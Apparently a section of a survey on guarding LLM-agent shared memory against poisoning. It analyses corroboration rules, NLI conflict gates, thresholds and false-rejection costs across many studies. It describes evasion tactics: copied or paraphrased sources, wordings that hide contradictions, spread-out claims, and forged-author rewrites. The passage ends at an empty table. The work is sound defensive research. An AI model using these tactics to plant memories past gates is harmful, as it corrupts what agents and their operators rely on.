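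*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* shows that this can fail badly with false sources, even without an adaptive attacker. When the agents and the checker ran on Claude Opus 5, A-MemGuard's consistency check held back about half of all candidates, including a third of the true ones, but none of the false ones. Every false candidate came with supporting text.

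The gate needs support from a text that the attacker couldn't have written. For the refund claim, this could be the shop's log of approvals, and the gate would block the claim if the log had no entry for Harlow Dental. But no such record exists for most of what an agent learns, so some designs check for agreement between several sources instead.

### Corroboration and copying

Agreement is much weaker evidence when sources copy each other. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a source is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report triples the odds, so three reports raise the chance to 75%. If two of them are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the chance is only 25%. An attacker can make copies with almost no effort, and agents make more when they summarise what they have read.

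Several designs therefore don't count repetition as support. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) treats repeated observations as correlated evidence instead of votes. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), repeated untrusted items don't count, and no item can corroborate itself. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) updates the probability of each belief as evidence arrives, but uses provenance to cap the effect. *PerMIT* (2026) counts endorsements only from distinct, verified identities. If a memory needs three endorsements and an attacker can control at most two identities, a poisoned memory also needs an endorsement from at least one honest party, who could still give it by mistake.

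In *Before It Persists*, Pandey (2026) tested his system, SAGE-Mem, against attacks. It stores observations as evidence and promotes them to belief only if they have enough support, come from independent sources and don't conflict. On conversations with planted poison, a system that filtered memories only at retrieval stored every attack, while SAGE-Mem stored 0.4%. The score for completing legitimate tasks under attack fell from 0.655 to 0.418, or from 0.642 to 0.460 according to the paper's conference abstract. These figures measure the whole system, which also checks sources at retrieval, so they don't isolate the effect of the promotion rule. RSum, another method in the comparison, performed almost the same as SAGE-Mem, storing 0.4% of the attacks and scoring 0.410 on legitimate tasks.

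SAGE-Mem did much worse when the agent browsed the web. In one test, it stored 64.5% of the attacks that tried to overwrite correct answers. Pandey then wrote a version for browsing, which blocked all 388 attempts. In a broader test with five types of attack, an extended version stored 3.7% of attacks, compared with 25.5% for SAGE-Mem, but the score for legitimate tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.095.

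A rule that requires independent sources also has to detect copies. The shared-memory benchmark tests this by giving an agent two sources for the same claim, which may be true or false. The second source is an exact copy of the first, a reworded copy or an independent statement. The table shows how often each rule stored the claim, with each figure based on 20 to 40 runs.

| Rule for storing a claim | Exact copy: false / true | Reworded copy: false / true | Independent source: false / true |
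|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 90% / 95% | 95% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Prompted language model decides | 55% / 50% | 57% / 55% | 80% / 93% |
| Two sources, with copies detected by similar wording | 0% / 0% | 72% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Two sources, with copies detected by entailment in both directions | 0% / 0% | 10% / 15% | 95% / 95% |
| Two sources, with copies known in advance | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 90% |

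An attacker can evade the wording check by paraphrasing. Checking for entailment works much better, because a paraphrase and its original normally entail each other. But two honest witnesses' reports of the same fact may also entail each other, so this method could mistake real corroboration for copying. The independent sources in the benchmark evidently differed enough to avoid this.

Even with perfect information about what was copied, the rule stored nearly all the false claims that had an independent second source. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and an attacker can write two documents that share no visible origin. The requirement also blocks most of what an agent could usefully learn. Across all the benchmark's scenarios, the wording-based rule admitted 12% to 31% of false candidates but only 5% to 13% of true ones, probably because few true facts had a second source that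 counted as independent under the rule.

Agents can also create apparent agreement without an attacker's help. When agents running on Claude Opus 5 could no longer read the shared memory, the number of statements they proposed per run fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so most of their proposals had come from reading what was already stored. This repetition hardly affected how many false statements entered memory in this test, but the system was admitting everything, and a gate that counts agreement might be more vulnerable.

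### Supported facts that combine into an unsupported memory

A memory can also lack support even though every fact in it is true. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The conversation may establish both the move and the job without connecting them. A gate that splits the memory into "The user moved to Boston" and "The user has a new job" finds support for both, and so admits the memory with its unsupported "because".

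Liu and Zhao prove that if two memories differ only in a relation that is lost when they are split into single claims, the checker receives the same input for both and has to give them the same score. A better model cannot fix this. They also tested three prompted models without an attacker. Qwen3-30B caught 16.5% of unsupported relations when it checked single claims and 60.8% when it judged each memory as a whole. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B caught none with single claims, but 93.7% and 59.5% with whole memories. A support gate should therefore also check the original statement, even though splitting helps a trained classifier find contradictions.

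In one unedited case, a conversation said that Sharon Brown aspired to establish a sports academy and, separately, that her social circle was supportive. The memory writer recorded that she was actively building the academy with her circle's support. It had turned an aspiration into a current activity and general support into support for the academy.

A gate can make the opposite error, rejecting a true memory, when it compares the memory with one passage at a time. Suppose one message says "My new job is at the Bristol office" and another says "I start my new job in March". Together they support "The user starts at the Bristol office in March", but neither does alone. If the entailment probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.7, a gate that uses the higher probability rejects the memory. Liu and Zhao prove that any gate of this kind does this whenever each passage on its own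 scores below the threshold. A conflict gate can miss the conflict over Priya's refund for the same reason.

The evidence for real memories is often scattered. In a sample of 400 memories from two datasets, the passages that the memory writer cited were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories from one dataset and 51.0% from the other. A search through the earlier conversation found the missing support for about 60% of those memories. The three models then decided which memories to admit from a set of 313 with support and 78 without.

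| Model | What it checked | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Cited passages | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Cited passages and earlier conversation | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | The same, checking each fact and relation | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cited passages | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cited passages and earlier conversation | 76.9% | 97.1% |
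| Gemma 4 31B | The same, checking each fact and relation | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cited passages | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cited passages and earlier conversation | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The same, checking each fact and relation | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Even the best setting admitted more than half of the unsupported memories. More context led Gemma and Llama to admit more valid memories, but also more invalid ones.

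A further experiment with Qwen suggests why. Liu and Zhao constructed memories that combined plausible facts from different passages into a relation that none of the passages supported. The model accepted 65% to 88% of them, depending on the method of checking. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant text of the same length, it accepted at most 10%. The related facts made the false connection seem supported. An attacker might exploit this by planting several harmless statements that suggest a false one, though Liu and Zhao tested only errors that involved no attacker.

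Checking more details can also make models reject valid memories. When the models had to verify four additional true facts, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. Wrongly rejecting memories can cause failures. In tests where a question depended on one memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points. Distorting a memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 points on questions that the distortion affected.

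## Setting the threshold and counting false rejections

A gate that rejects true memories does harm of its own, and how often it does so depends on its threshold. Lowering a conflict gate's threshold blocks more poison but also more legitimate candidates. Three rates describe the result:

- Recall is the share of poisoned candidates that the gate blocks. The rest are false admissions.
- The false-rejection rate is the share of legitimate candidates that the gate blocks.
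- Precision is the share of blocked candidates that are poisoned.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 memories, of which 100 (1%) are poisoned. At a threshold of 0.9, the gate has 80% recall and a 5% false-rejection rate. The table compares this threshold with two others, using made-up rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-rejection rate | Poisoned writes blocked | Legitimate writes blocked | Precision |
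|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90% | 12% | 90 | 1,188 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

At 0.9, about six of every seven rejections are mistakes, because legitimate candidates are so much more common than poisoned ones. With π for the share of candidates that are poisoned, r for recall and f for the false-rejection rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

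If half the candidates were poisoned, the same gate would have a precision of 94%. High precision on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of high precision in use. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a prompted GPT-4o-mini judged 617 pairs of document passages with no attacker present, and 221 of the pairs were real conflicts. It found 79% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 396 pairs, so 95% of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of pairs were conflicts, the same error rates would give a precision of 26%.

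Low precision makes alarms hard to use. When Sami and colleagues prompted language models to find contradictions directly, without their two-stage search, false alarms outnumbered real contradictions by seven or eight to one, and they judged the output impractical for people to review. The gate in the example is only slightly better, at about six to one. At 80% recall, its false-rejection rate would have to fall to 0.8% for half its rejections to be correct.

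Published figures don't always use these three rates. For example, the contamination rate Zhang and Li report for their support gate also depends on how many false statements reach the gate.

### When a rejection is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a particular candidate is poisoned, C_R the cost of rejecting a legitimate candidate and C_A the cost of admitting a poisoned one. Admitting the candidate costs pC_A on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p)C_R. Rejection is cheaper when

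p > C_R / (C_R + C_A).

If a lost memory costs the shop $10 in staff time and a false refund permission costs it $1,990, the shop should reject any candidate with more than a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. If 1% of candidates of this kind are poisoned, the shop should reject even a candidate for which the gate has no evidence either way, because its chance of being poisoned is 1%.

C_A should also reflect the chance that the stored poison never takes effect. In the MPBench tests on the agent OpenClaw, only about 17% of the planted entries that reached memory later influenced the agent's behaviour. At that rate, the average cost of a false admission falls from $1,990 to about $346, and the cut-off rises from 0.5% to 2.8%. The shop should then admit the candidate for which the gate has no information.

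The checker in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* has a deliberately low threshold of 0.40 because a person decides every flagged conflict. A false alarm adds one decision, while a miss lets a contradiction into the store unnoticed. The threshold had no effect in the main tests, though, because the model's conflict predictions all had confidence scores between 0.85 and 0.99. Any threshold below 0.85 would have produced the same decisions.

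### Why the contradiction score can't stand in for p

The cost rule requires the probability that an update is poisoned. A contradiction score doesn't measure that probability, because a legitimate update can contradict a stored memory and a poisoned one may not contradict anything in memory.

Even as an estimate of contradiction, the score depends on how common contradictions were in the training data. One in every three sentences written for SNLI was a contradiction, so the starting odds of a contradiction are 1:2. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on such data, 90% of the pairs it scores at 0.9 are contradictions, so that score raises the odds to 9:1, a factor of 18. If only 1% of an agent's candidates contradict a policy, the starting odds are 1:99, and the same factor raises them to 18:99, a probability of 15%.

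Real classifiers aren't perfectly calibrated either. For one of his two collections of privacy policies, Brackin sent the language-model panel 263 pairs that the DeBERTa classifier had scored above 0.5, and the panel confirmed 25 of them as contradictions. The panel may have been too strict, but it would have had to dismiss more than 100 real contradictions for even half of the pairs to be contradictory.

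An operator can estimate p by labelling past candidates, grouping them by score and measuring the share of poisoned candidates in each group. If 1% of candidates are poisoned, 1,000 labelled candidates contain only about ten poisoned ones, too few to estimate each group's share accurately. The estimate also goes out of date when attackers change their methods.

No threshold can separate poisoned candidates from legitimate ones if they get the same score. This happened in the January 2026 study by Sunil and colleagues, which included an attacker but no NLI classifier. Their gate combined keyword rules, code checks and a prompted language model's judgement into a trust score from 0 to 1. They tested it on 101 poisoned queries that tried to redirect one patient's records to another's.

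In the run described earlier, GPT-4o-mini was both agent and guard, and the gate rejected all 23 candidates, none of which scored above 0.4. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, 151 candidates reached the gate. It rejected 69, which scored between 0.28 and 0.40, and admitted 82, which all scored exactly 1.0. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned.

Any threshold between 0.40 and 1.0 would have given the same result with Gemini. A stricter filter at retrieval wouldn't have helped either, because the poisoned and legitimate entries in memory had identical scores. Both models are now old, and newer ones might judge the queries better. But the score also used the dataset's correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have.

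### More comparisons, more false rejections

Classifier tests usually measure errors per pair of texts, which understates false rejections by a gate that makes several comparisons. With a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison and ten independent comparisons, a legitimate candidate has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% chance of rejection. Among the 9,900 legitimate writes in the example, that is about 950 false rejections. To keep the rate per candidate at 1%, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per comparison.

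*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports a test of a prompted language model with no attacker. For each question the agent answered, the model checked ten retrieved memories and dropped any it rated untrustworthy. It dropped 2.2% of the memories. Independent errors at that rate would have removed at least one memory from 20% of questions, but only 14.9% lost any, which shows how much real errors can fall on the same questions.

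Long candidates have a similar effect. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 22 of 300 consistent passages when each contained one claim, and 56 of 300 when each contained six. If errors on each claim were independent, it would have wrongly flagged about 110 of the six-claim passages. It found about 85% of contradictions at both lengths, so in this test longer passages gave reviewers more false alarms to check but didn't lead to more missed contradictions.

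### An NLI guard on merging memories

*MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of an NLI classifier applied when memory is written. MELD is a system that lets several agents combine what they know. When a claim arrives from another agent, MELD finds the most similar stored claim by comparing embeddings, and a small DeBERTa cross-encoder checks whether the two contradict each other. If they do, MELD keeps both and links them as a conflict. If they don't, and their similarity is at least 0.90, it can merge them. The classifier is mainly there to prevent false merges, in which two different facts become one. MELD assumes honest participants, so these tests had no attacker.

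Lovén and colleagues built 104 test pairs from 26 facts, and a quarter of the pairs were contradictions. Using embeddings alone, MELD wrongly merged 7 of the 78 pairs that it should have kept apart. With the DeBERTa classifier, it wrongly merged only 1 (1.3%). Across three embedding models, the false-merge rate was at most 1.3% with DeBERTa and 2.6% to 3.8% with a RoBERTa classifier. These results differ by only a few pairs, so they are weak evidence that DeBERTa is better at preventing false merges.

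The figures for conflicts are more relevant to a conflict gate. With DeBERTa, MELD found 96% of the contradictions, and 76% of its conflict alarms were correct. Those rates correspond to 25 of 26 contradictions found and 8 false alarms among the other 78 pairs. If 1% of pairs were contradictions instead of 25%, about 9% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

The similarity threshold mattered as much as the classifier. MELD acts on a contradiction verdict whenever the similarity between the two claims is at least 0.12. When Lovén and colleagues raised that minimum to the merge threshold of 0.90, MELD found only 23% of the contradictions, because contradictory claims often use quite different words.

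Both thresholds were set using nine development pairs, one of which was also in the test set. The settings worked equally well with two versions of the MiniLM embedding model. With a third model, mpnet, the average F1 over the four kinds of pair fell from 0.845 to 0.784, because its similarity scores have a different scale. An operator who changes the embedding model therefore has to set the thresholds again, even if the NLI classifier stays the same.

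A second test used 48 pairs from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. In eight of them, one text contradicted the other because a value had changed. The classifier caught all eight, but only 38.1% of its alarms were correct because it also flagged 13 of the other 40 pairs (32.5%). A false alarm in MELD adds an unnecessary link and some work for whoever resolves conflicts, but in a conflict gate it would be a false rejection. At that false-alarm rate, the gate in the example would block about 3,200 of its 9,900 legitimate writes. With only 40 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%.

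Eight cases are too few to estimate reliably how often a classifier misses contradictions. One that misses 30% of them would still catch all eight about 6% of the time. Contradictions made by swapping values may also be easier to detect than those people write. In *eTracer* (2026), a DeBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI detected about a third of 24 natural contradictions, half of which required combining several sentences. A version fine-tuned on constructed contradictions detected only one.

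MELD limits false alarms by checking each new claim against at most two stored claims, so it can miss a contradiction with any of the others. That risk is hard to accept in a gate that protects a rulebook, because the policy a candidate violates may not be the one it most resembles.

### Setting the threshold from harmless data

An operator usually has many legitimate candidates and few examples of attacks, and so may set the threshold from the legitimate ones alone. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) does this for a filter that uses embeddings instead of NLI to look for coordinated poison in retrieved passages. The method scores a set of harmless retrievals and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of their scores. At the 95th percentile, about 5% of harmless retrievals should trigger the filter. As in MELD, the threshold is specific to one embedding model.

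A small sample makes the percentile unreliable. Conformal calibration, a statistical method, allows for this by putting a limit on the false-positive rate. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, applied it to a prompted language model that checks memories at retrieval, with attackers planting groups of related entries. The model gives each of four retrieved memories a probability of being malicious, and the highest becomes the batch's score. They scored N batches known to be clean and set a threshold that few of them exceeded. If a new clean batch resembles those N, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is then at most

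α + 1/(N + 1),

where α is the intended false-positive rate. With α = 5% and N = 30, the limit is 8.2%.

In an abstract for the same work, Deshmukh and Das write that MemShield stays within this limit, but Deshmukh and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 9.6% in their presentation. The rate exceeded 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset. One likely reason is that the limit covers only the language model. MemShield also flags a batch when its memories share writers, times or contexts. The threshold for this second check is the 95th percentile of clean scores, so it alone should flag about 5% of clean batches, and the two checks together could flag up to 13%.

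The limit also holds only on average over many calibration samples, so one unlucky sample of 30 can produce a threshold that is too low. Deshmukh and colleagues recommend at least 200 clean batches, which would lower the limit to 5.5%.

Limiting false positives doesn't guarantee that the check catches any poison. Mistral-7B gave even clean batches scores near 1, so calibration raised its threshold to 1.0 and the model caught nothing. Used alone, the other three models caught between 31% and 64% of poisoned batches, and the metadata check caught 99%.

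Conformal calibration could also set the threshold for a conflict gate. The operator would run legitimate candidates through the whole gate and calibrate on each candidate's highest contradiction score, which would account for the repeated comparisons. The guarantee would fail once new candidates stopped resembling the calibration sample. Adding 50 policies to the reference set could cause this, because each policy gives a candidate another chance of a high score. The operator would have to recalibrate after such a change.

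Others choose the threshold that gives the best final answers. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) describes a filter that keeps conversation turns likely to matter later. The filter does not check for contradictions, and the study involves no attacker. Of nine thresholds tried on 11,860 turns, a low one of 0.2 gave the best overall score, although it still discarded 72% of the turns. At 0.9, the score on reasoning questions fell from 46.7 to 32.7. A second run at 0.2 on the same benchmark scored 46.6 overall, compared with 48.5 the first time. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate that threshold's advantage, so an operator should confirm the choice on fresh data.

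Some gates are less sensitive. In *MemGuard* (2026), which uses a prompted verifier, results changed little between neighbouring thresholds.

### Catching contradictions without flagging lookalikes

Ordinary harmless text may be too easy a test, because the false rejections that matter most involve statements that resemble contradictions. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026) includes such cases in a benchmark for checking outgoing messages against a long conversation. The benchmark tested prompted language models as checkers and did not include an attacker. Panda works for MindTwin, whose product was one of the systems compared.

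Of the 161 drafts, 38 contradict the conversation, 61 are plainly consistent with it, and 62 look like contradictions but aren't, such as a message acknowledging that someone has changed their mind. The table gives the share of each group that the checkers flagged.

| Checker | What it received | Contradictions flagged | Ordinary drafts flagged | Lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindTwin (GPT-4o) | Its own memory | 42% | 0% | 2% |
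| GPT-4o | Retrieved passages | 97% | 23% | 43% |
| Claude | Retrieved passages | 92% | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini | Retrieved passages | 76% | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 95% | 26% | 63% |
| Claude | Whole conversation | 95% | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini | Whole conversation | 92% | 3% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Only the relevant turns | 100% | 25% | 58% |
| Claude | Only the relevant turns | 100% | 18% | 50% |
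| Gemini | Only the relevant turns | 100% | 7% | 13% |

The last three rows most closely resemble a conflict gate that has retrieved only the right reference statement. All three models caught every contradiction, but Claude flagged half of the lookalikes, compared with 8% when it had the whole conversation. Sami and colleagues found the same benefit when they gave GPT-5.1 the text around each policy clause. But GPT-4o did slightly worse on lookalikes when it had the whole conversation.

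Claude, when given the whole conversation, is arguably the best checker in the table, but if 1% of drafts were contradictory and the rest were ordinary, only about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

A correct alarm may also cite the wrong evidence. With retrieved passages, only 54% to 59% of the models' correct alarms cited a turn that the draft contradicted. A reviewer who sees an irrelevant policy beside a blocked memory might well release the memory.

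Real contradictions may be harder to catch than these figures suggest. Two human annotators agreed on only 36 of the original 74 contradictory drafts, and Panda removed most of the disputed ones. GPT-4o also flagged 71% of the contradictory drafts without access to the conversation, so some could be detected from their wording alone.

### The cost when nobody attacks

In September 2026, Bhowmik tested four defences on ordinary conversations, so every block was a false alarm. None used an NLI classifier. Three worked at the write stage: a list of suspicious phrases, a check on where each turn came from, and a prompted model that screened turns for anomalies. The fourth was the model that judged memories at retrieval. Both model-based defences ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

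The phrase list and the source check blocked nothing. The source check couldn't have blocked anything, because the dataset doesn't record where turns come from. The anomaly screen blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), the same three turns in each of three runs. At that rate, the gate in the example would wrongly reject about 40 memories instead of 495. But the study included no attacks, so it can't measure recall, and a screen may raise few false alarms because it rarely blocks anything.

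The retrieval check dropped far more memories. An audit of 50 of them found good reason to distrust only 2. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but only 3 of those drops turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The test found no measurable harm to overall accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8).

Average accuracy is an imprecise measure of this harm. Accuracy on one conversation changed by 6 and 9 points under two defences that blocked nothing, because the agent wrote different memories in different runs. An average over many questions can also hide one serious loss, such as a forgotten allergy. An operator should therefore count false rejections directly and look at what the gate rejected.

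The defences required little extra computation. The anomaly screen increased the agent's token use by 1.5%, the retrieval check by 3.0%, and all four defences together by 4.5%.

A conflict gate would probably block more of an ordinary conversation than the anomaly screen did, because honest updates would trigger it too.

### Separate thresholds and a queue for doubtful cases

Since costs differ between kinds of memory, one threshold for everything is a poor compromise. The costs below are illustrative.

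| Memory | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of a false admission | Reject if the chance of poison exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve refunds | $10 | $1,990 | 0.5% |
| A customer's delivery address | $10 | $90 | 10% |
| A customer's taste in music | $1 | $1 | 50% |

The gate shouldn't rely on the memory writer to classify a candidate. "Harlow Dental prefers to receive refunds without a manager's approval" looks like a preference but could affect payments. It would be safer to attach the threshold to the reference statement, so that anything the gate compares with the refund policy must meet the strict standard.

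The same reasoning shows when to hold a candidate for review. Suppose a review costs h and the reviewer always decides correctly. Holding is then cheaper than either admitting or rejecting when

h / C_A < p < 1 − h / C_R.

If a review costs $2, the shop should hold a claim about refund approval for review when its chance of being poisoned is between 0.1% and 80%. For a delivery address, the range is 2.2% to 80%. A memory about music is never worth reviewing, because the review costs more than either mistake.

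The range for refund approval is so wide that most such claims could end up in the queue. Even if the gate in the example held only the 575 candidates that it would otherwise reject, a reviewer spending two minutes on each would need about 19 hours. The agent also can't use a held memory until it has been reviewed, so a slow review does some of the same harm as a rejection.

Review worked well in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The 860 incoming passages produced 173 items for review, of which only 7 were false alarms. With review, the false passage reached the answering model in 18% of affected questions, down from 85%. But conflicts were common in this test, and the reviewer was a simulation that always chose the right version.

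*When Not to Write Memory* shows how large the queue can become. Its system, GovMem, checks whether the support for a memory comes from independent sources and looks for evidence against it, then stores, rejects or holds the memory. It doesn't use an NLI classifier. The table compares GovMem with three other policies on 120 candidate memories from the project's own agents. People had labelled each candidate as safe to store or not, and the test didn't include a live attacker.

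| Policy | Stored automatically | Share of those that were unsafe | Share of all candidates held | Share of safe candidates stored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 105 | 37.1% | 4.2% | 98.5% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 72 | 9.7% | 37.5% | 97.0% |
| Hold everything without independent support | 61 | 3.3% | 49.2% | 88.1% |
| GovMem | 31 | 3.2% | 69.2% | 44.8% |

At GovMem's rate, 10,000 writes would produce about 6,900 reviews. The simpler rule in the third row was almost exactly as safe and stored nearly twice as many of the safe candidates without review. GovMem's low error rate is based on one unsafe memory among 31. On the 35 candidates set aside for testing, 11.1% of the memories it stored were unsafe.

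Reviewers also make mistakes, contrary to the formula's assumption. In a harder test with 133 candidates from coding agents, two people independently chose whether to store, reject or hold each one, and they agreed on only 59%. They mostly disagreed over whether to reject or hold suspicious candidates. After discussion, they judged none of the 133 safe to store automatically, even though 11 had passed an automated verification check.

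## Wording that hides a contradiction

Any threshold works only if poisoned candidates get high contradiction scores, but attackers can choose wordings that conflict with a policy and still score low. The memory writer usually rephrases the attacker's text before the gate receives it, but a faithful summary keeps the exceptions, numbers and qualifications that hide the conflict, so rephrasing often won't expose it.

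### Six kinds of evasive wording

A classifier could label any of these candidates neutral, although a good one may get several right.

| Wording | Reference statement | Candidate | What the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | All visitors must wear a badge. | Visitors from head office don't need a badge. | Visitors from head office are visitors. |
| Hedge | The library is closed on Sundays. | The library may be open on some Sundays. | An agent may act on the possibility as if it were a fact. |
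| Presupposition | The museum has no café. | The museum's café closes at five. | A café can't close unless it exists. |
| Changed number | Members may borrow up to five books. | Ana, a member, may borrow seven books. | Seven is more than five. |
| Implied consequence | The shop sells nothing that contains nuts. | The shop sells marzipan. | Marzipan contains almonds. |
| Claims spread over entries | Only members may use the pool. | "Dana isn't a member" and, a week later, "Dana may use the pool." | The two entries conflict with the rule only when combined. |

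An exception covers a narrower group than the rule, and pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise are often labelled neutral in the training data. Organisations also write general rules in one place and real exceptions in another, so an operator who wants to block every unlisted exception needs a stricter test than the usual definition of contradiction. Conditions have the same effect. For example, "Visitors don't need a badge during fire drills" conflicts with the rule only during a drill.

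Neutral is arguably the right label for the hedged sentence. The harm comes later, if a summary drops the word "may" and the gate doesn't screen summaries.

A presupposition is something that must already be true for a sentence to make sense. It remains when the sentence is negated, so "The museum's café doesn't close at five" also implies that there is a café. The candidate's main point is the closing time, and the reference statement contains no closing time to compare it with. *Let's CONFER* (2025) is an NLI dataset about presuppositions in conditional sentences, such as "If it rains, Tom will bring his umbrella", which normally implies that Tom owns an umbrella.

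Two texts that differ only in a number share almost every word. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, argue that the shared words dominate a classifier's representation of the two texts, so it overlooks the difference between water boiling at 100°C and at 90°C. They infer this from how classifiers work and don't measure it. The small test of MELD described earlier gives some evidence against this, since its DeBERTa classifier caught all eight changed values. Limits such as "up to five" are probably harder, because the classifier has to compare two quantities as well as notice that they differ.

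Recognising the contradiction in the marzipan pair requires a fact that neither sentence contains. The agent's own language model has probably learned that fact, but a small classifier may not have.

A better classifier could catch more of the exceptions, presuppositions, changed numbers and implied consequences, but it would still miss the pool example, because neutral is the correct label for each entry on its own.

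### Shortcuts in place of meaning

Some of these failures come from the classifiers' training data. When annotators had to write a false sentence for SNLI or MultiNLI, they often negated the original. Words such as "nobody" and "never" therefore became a clue to the contradiction label, and by 2018 researchers had shown that a classifier could often predict the label from the second sentence alone. A classifier that relies on such words will tend to give too high a contradiction score to legitimate sentences that contain a negation, and too low a score to conflicting sentences that don't, such as "A badge is optional for visitors".

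In 2019, McCoy and colleagues released HANS, a test set for shortcuts based on shared words. As *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) explains, it targets three of them:

- Lexical overlap means assuming that a premise entails any sentence built from its words. "The guard stopped the visitor" doesn't entail "The visitor stopped the guard".
- The subsequence shortcut applies the same assumption to any unbroken string of words. "The visitor behind the guard left" doesn't entail "The guard left".
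- The constituent shortcut applies it to any complete phrase. "If the alarm sounds, the doors lock" doesn't entail "The alarm sounds".

These shortcuts matter when a candidate swaps the roles in a policy. "Clerks approve managers' expenses" uses the same words as "Managers approve clerks' expenses". If the classifier labels the pair entailment, the candidate passes both a support gate and a conflict gate. But HANS doesn't measure missed contradictions directly, because it combines neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment.

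Adversarial NLI followed in 2020. People wrote hypotheses to fool a live classifier and kept the ones it got wrong. Researchers then trained a stronger classifier with those examples and repeated the process. In all three rounds, people still found sentences that fooled the current classifier.

Trained classifiers can still do badly on HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), the 2018 model BERT-base scored 84.6% on MultiNLI after ordinary training, but 9.5% on HANS pairs in which the two sentences share words but the first does not entail the second. The fine-tuned models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, although only half are entailments. The DeBERTa classifiers that a gate would more likely use are newer than BERT-base and may do better.

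Current language models rely on shortcuts too. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted words from test pairs and measured how much of each system's above-chance performance remained. With the nouns deleted, a reader can hardly tell what a sentence is about, but every system that answered directly, whatever its size, kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI. A model with 90% accuracy on the full sentences would still get 54% to 74% right without the nouns. On Adversarial NLI, the systems kept only 14% to 29% of their above-chance performance.

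To check whether memorised test questions explained the difference, the study also used 368 new pairs that no model could have seen. All eight language models held up better on new pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on pairs without its cues. They lost this advantage when the test also removed function words such as "the" and "of". It remains open whether models that reason before they answer avoid the problem.

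Prompted models may get part of their high accuracy on clear MultiNLI pairs from cues that annotators left in the text, which an attacker has no reason to include in a poisoned memory.

### Edits that follow fixed rules

Giri and colleagues tested how the type of edit affects detection. Their screening system combines an NLI classifier with other signs of poisoning, such as suspicious phrases and disagreement between documents. The attacker edited documents by fixed rules and never adapted to the system. The table shows the share of poisoned samples the system caught, first on general-knowledge documents and then on 40 rules for writing secure code.

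| Edit | General knowledge | Secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Appended instruction to override the text | 100% | 100% |
| Appended contradicting statement | 53% | 0% |
| False qualifiers and hedges | 20% | 0% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% | 58% |

Each figure comes from only 12 to 15 poisoned samples, so only large differences mean much. The system caught every obvious command but few hedges. It did better on swapped values in the coding rules because they clashed with other rules in the collection, but it found only 7 of 12 and raised 17 false alarms. It had no trusted statements to compare the documents with, so a conflict gate that retrieves the right policy should do better on swapped values.

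Hedging also lowered entailment scores on clean samples. Qwen 3.5 hedged its answers more than Llama 3.3 did, so the system wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of 85 clean samples with Qwen and none with Llama. A support gate would have the same problem with honest but cautious candidates.

### Attackers who adapt

There appears to be no published test of an NLI write gate against attackers who adapt their wording. Tests of other defences provide indirect evidence, and the most relevant rewrites come from Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, published in October. They rewrote every attack in MPBench in four ways:

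- A forged author makes the document look as if the account owner signed it.
- A forged request asks the assistant to remember the planted claim.
- An understated claim presents itself as background that instructs nobody.
- Conflict evasion declares the claim consistent with any existing policy.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent's later answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory, whereas MPBench's own attack success rate measures only whether the memory was stored.

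| Model and defence | Original attack | Forged author | Forged request | Understated claim | Conflict evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
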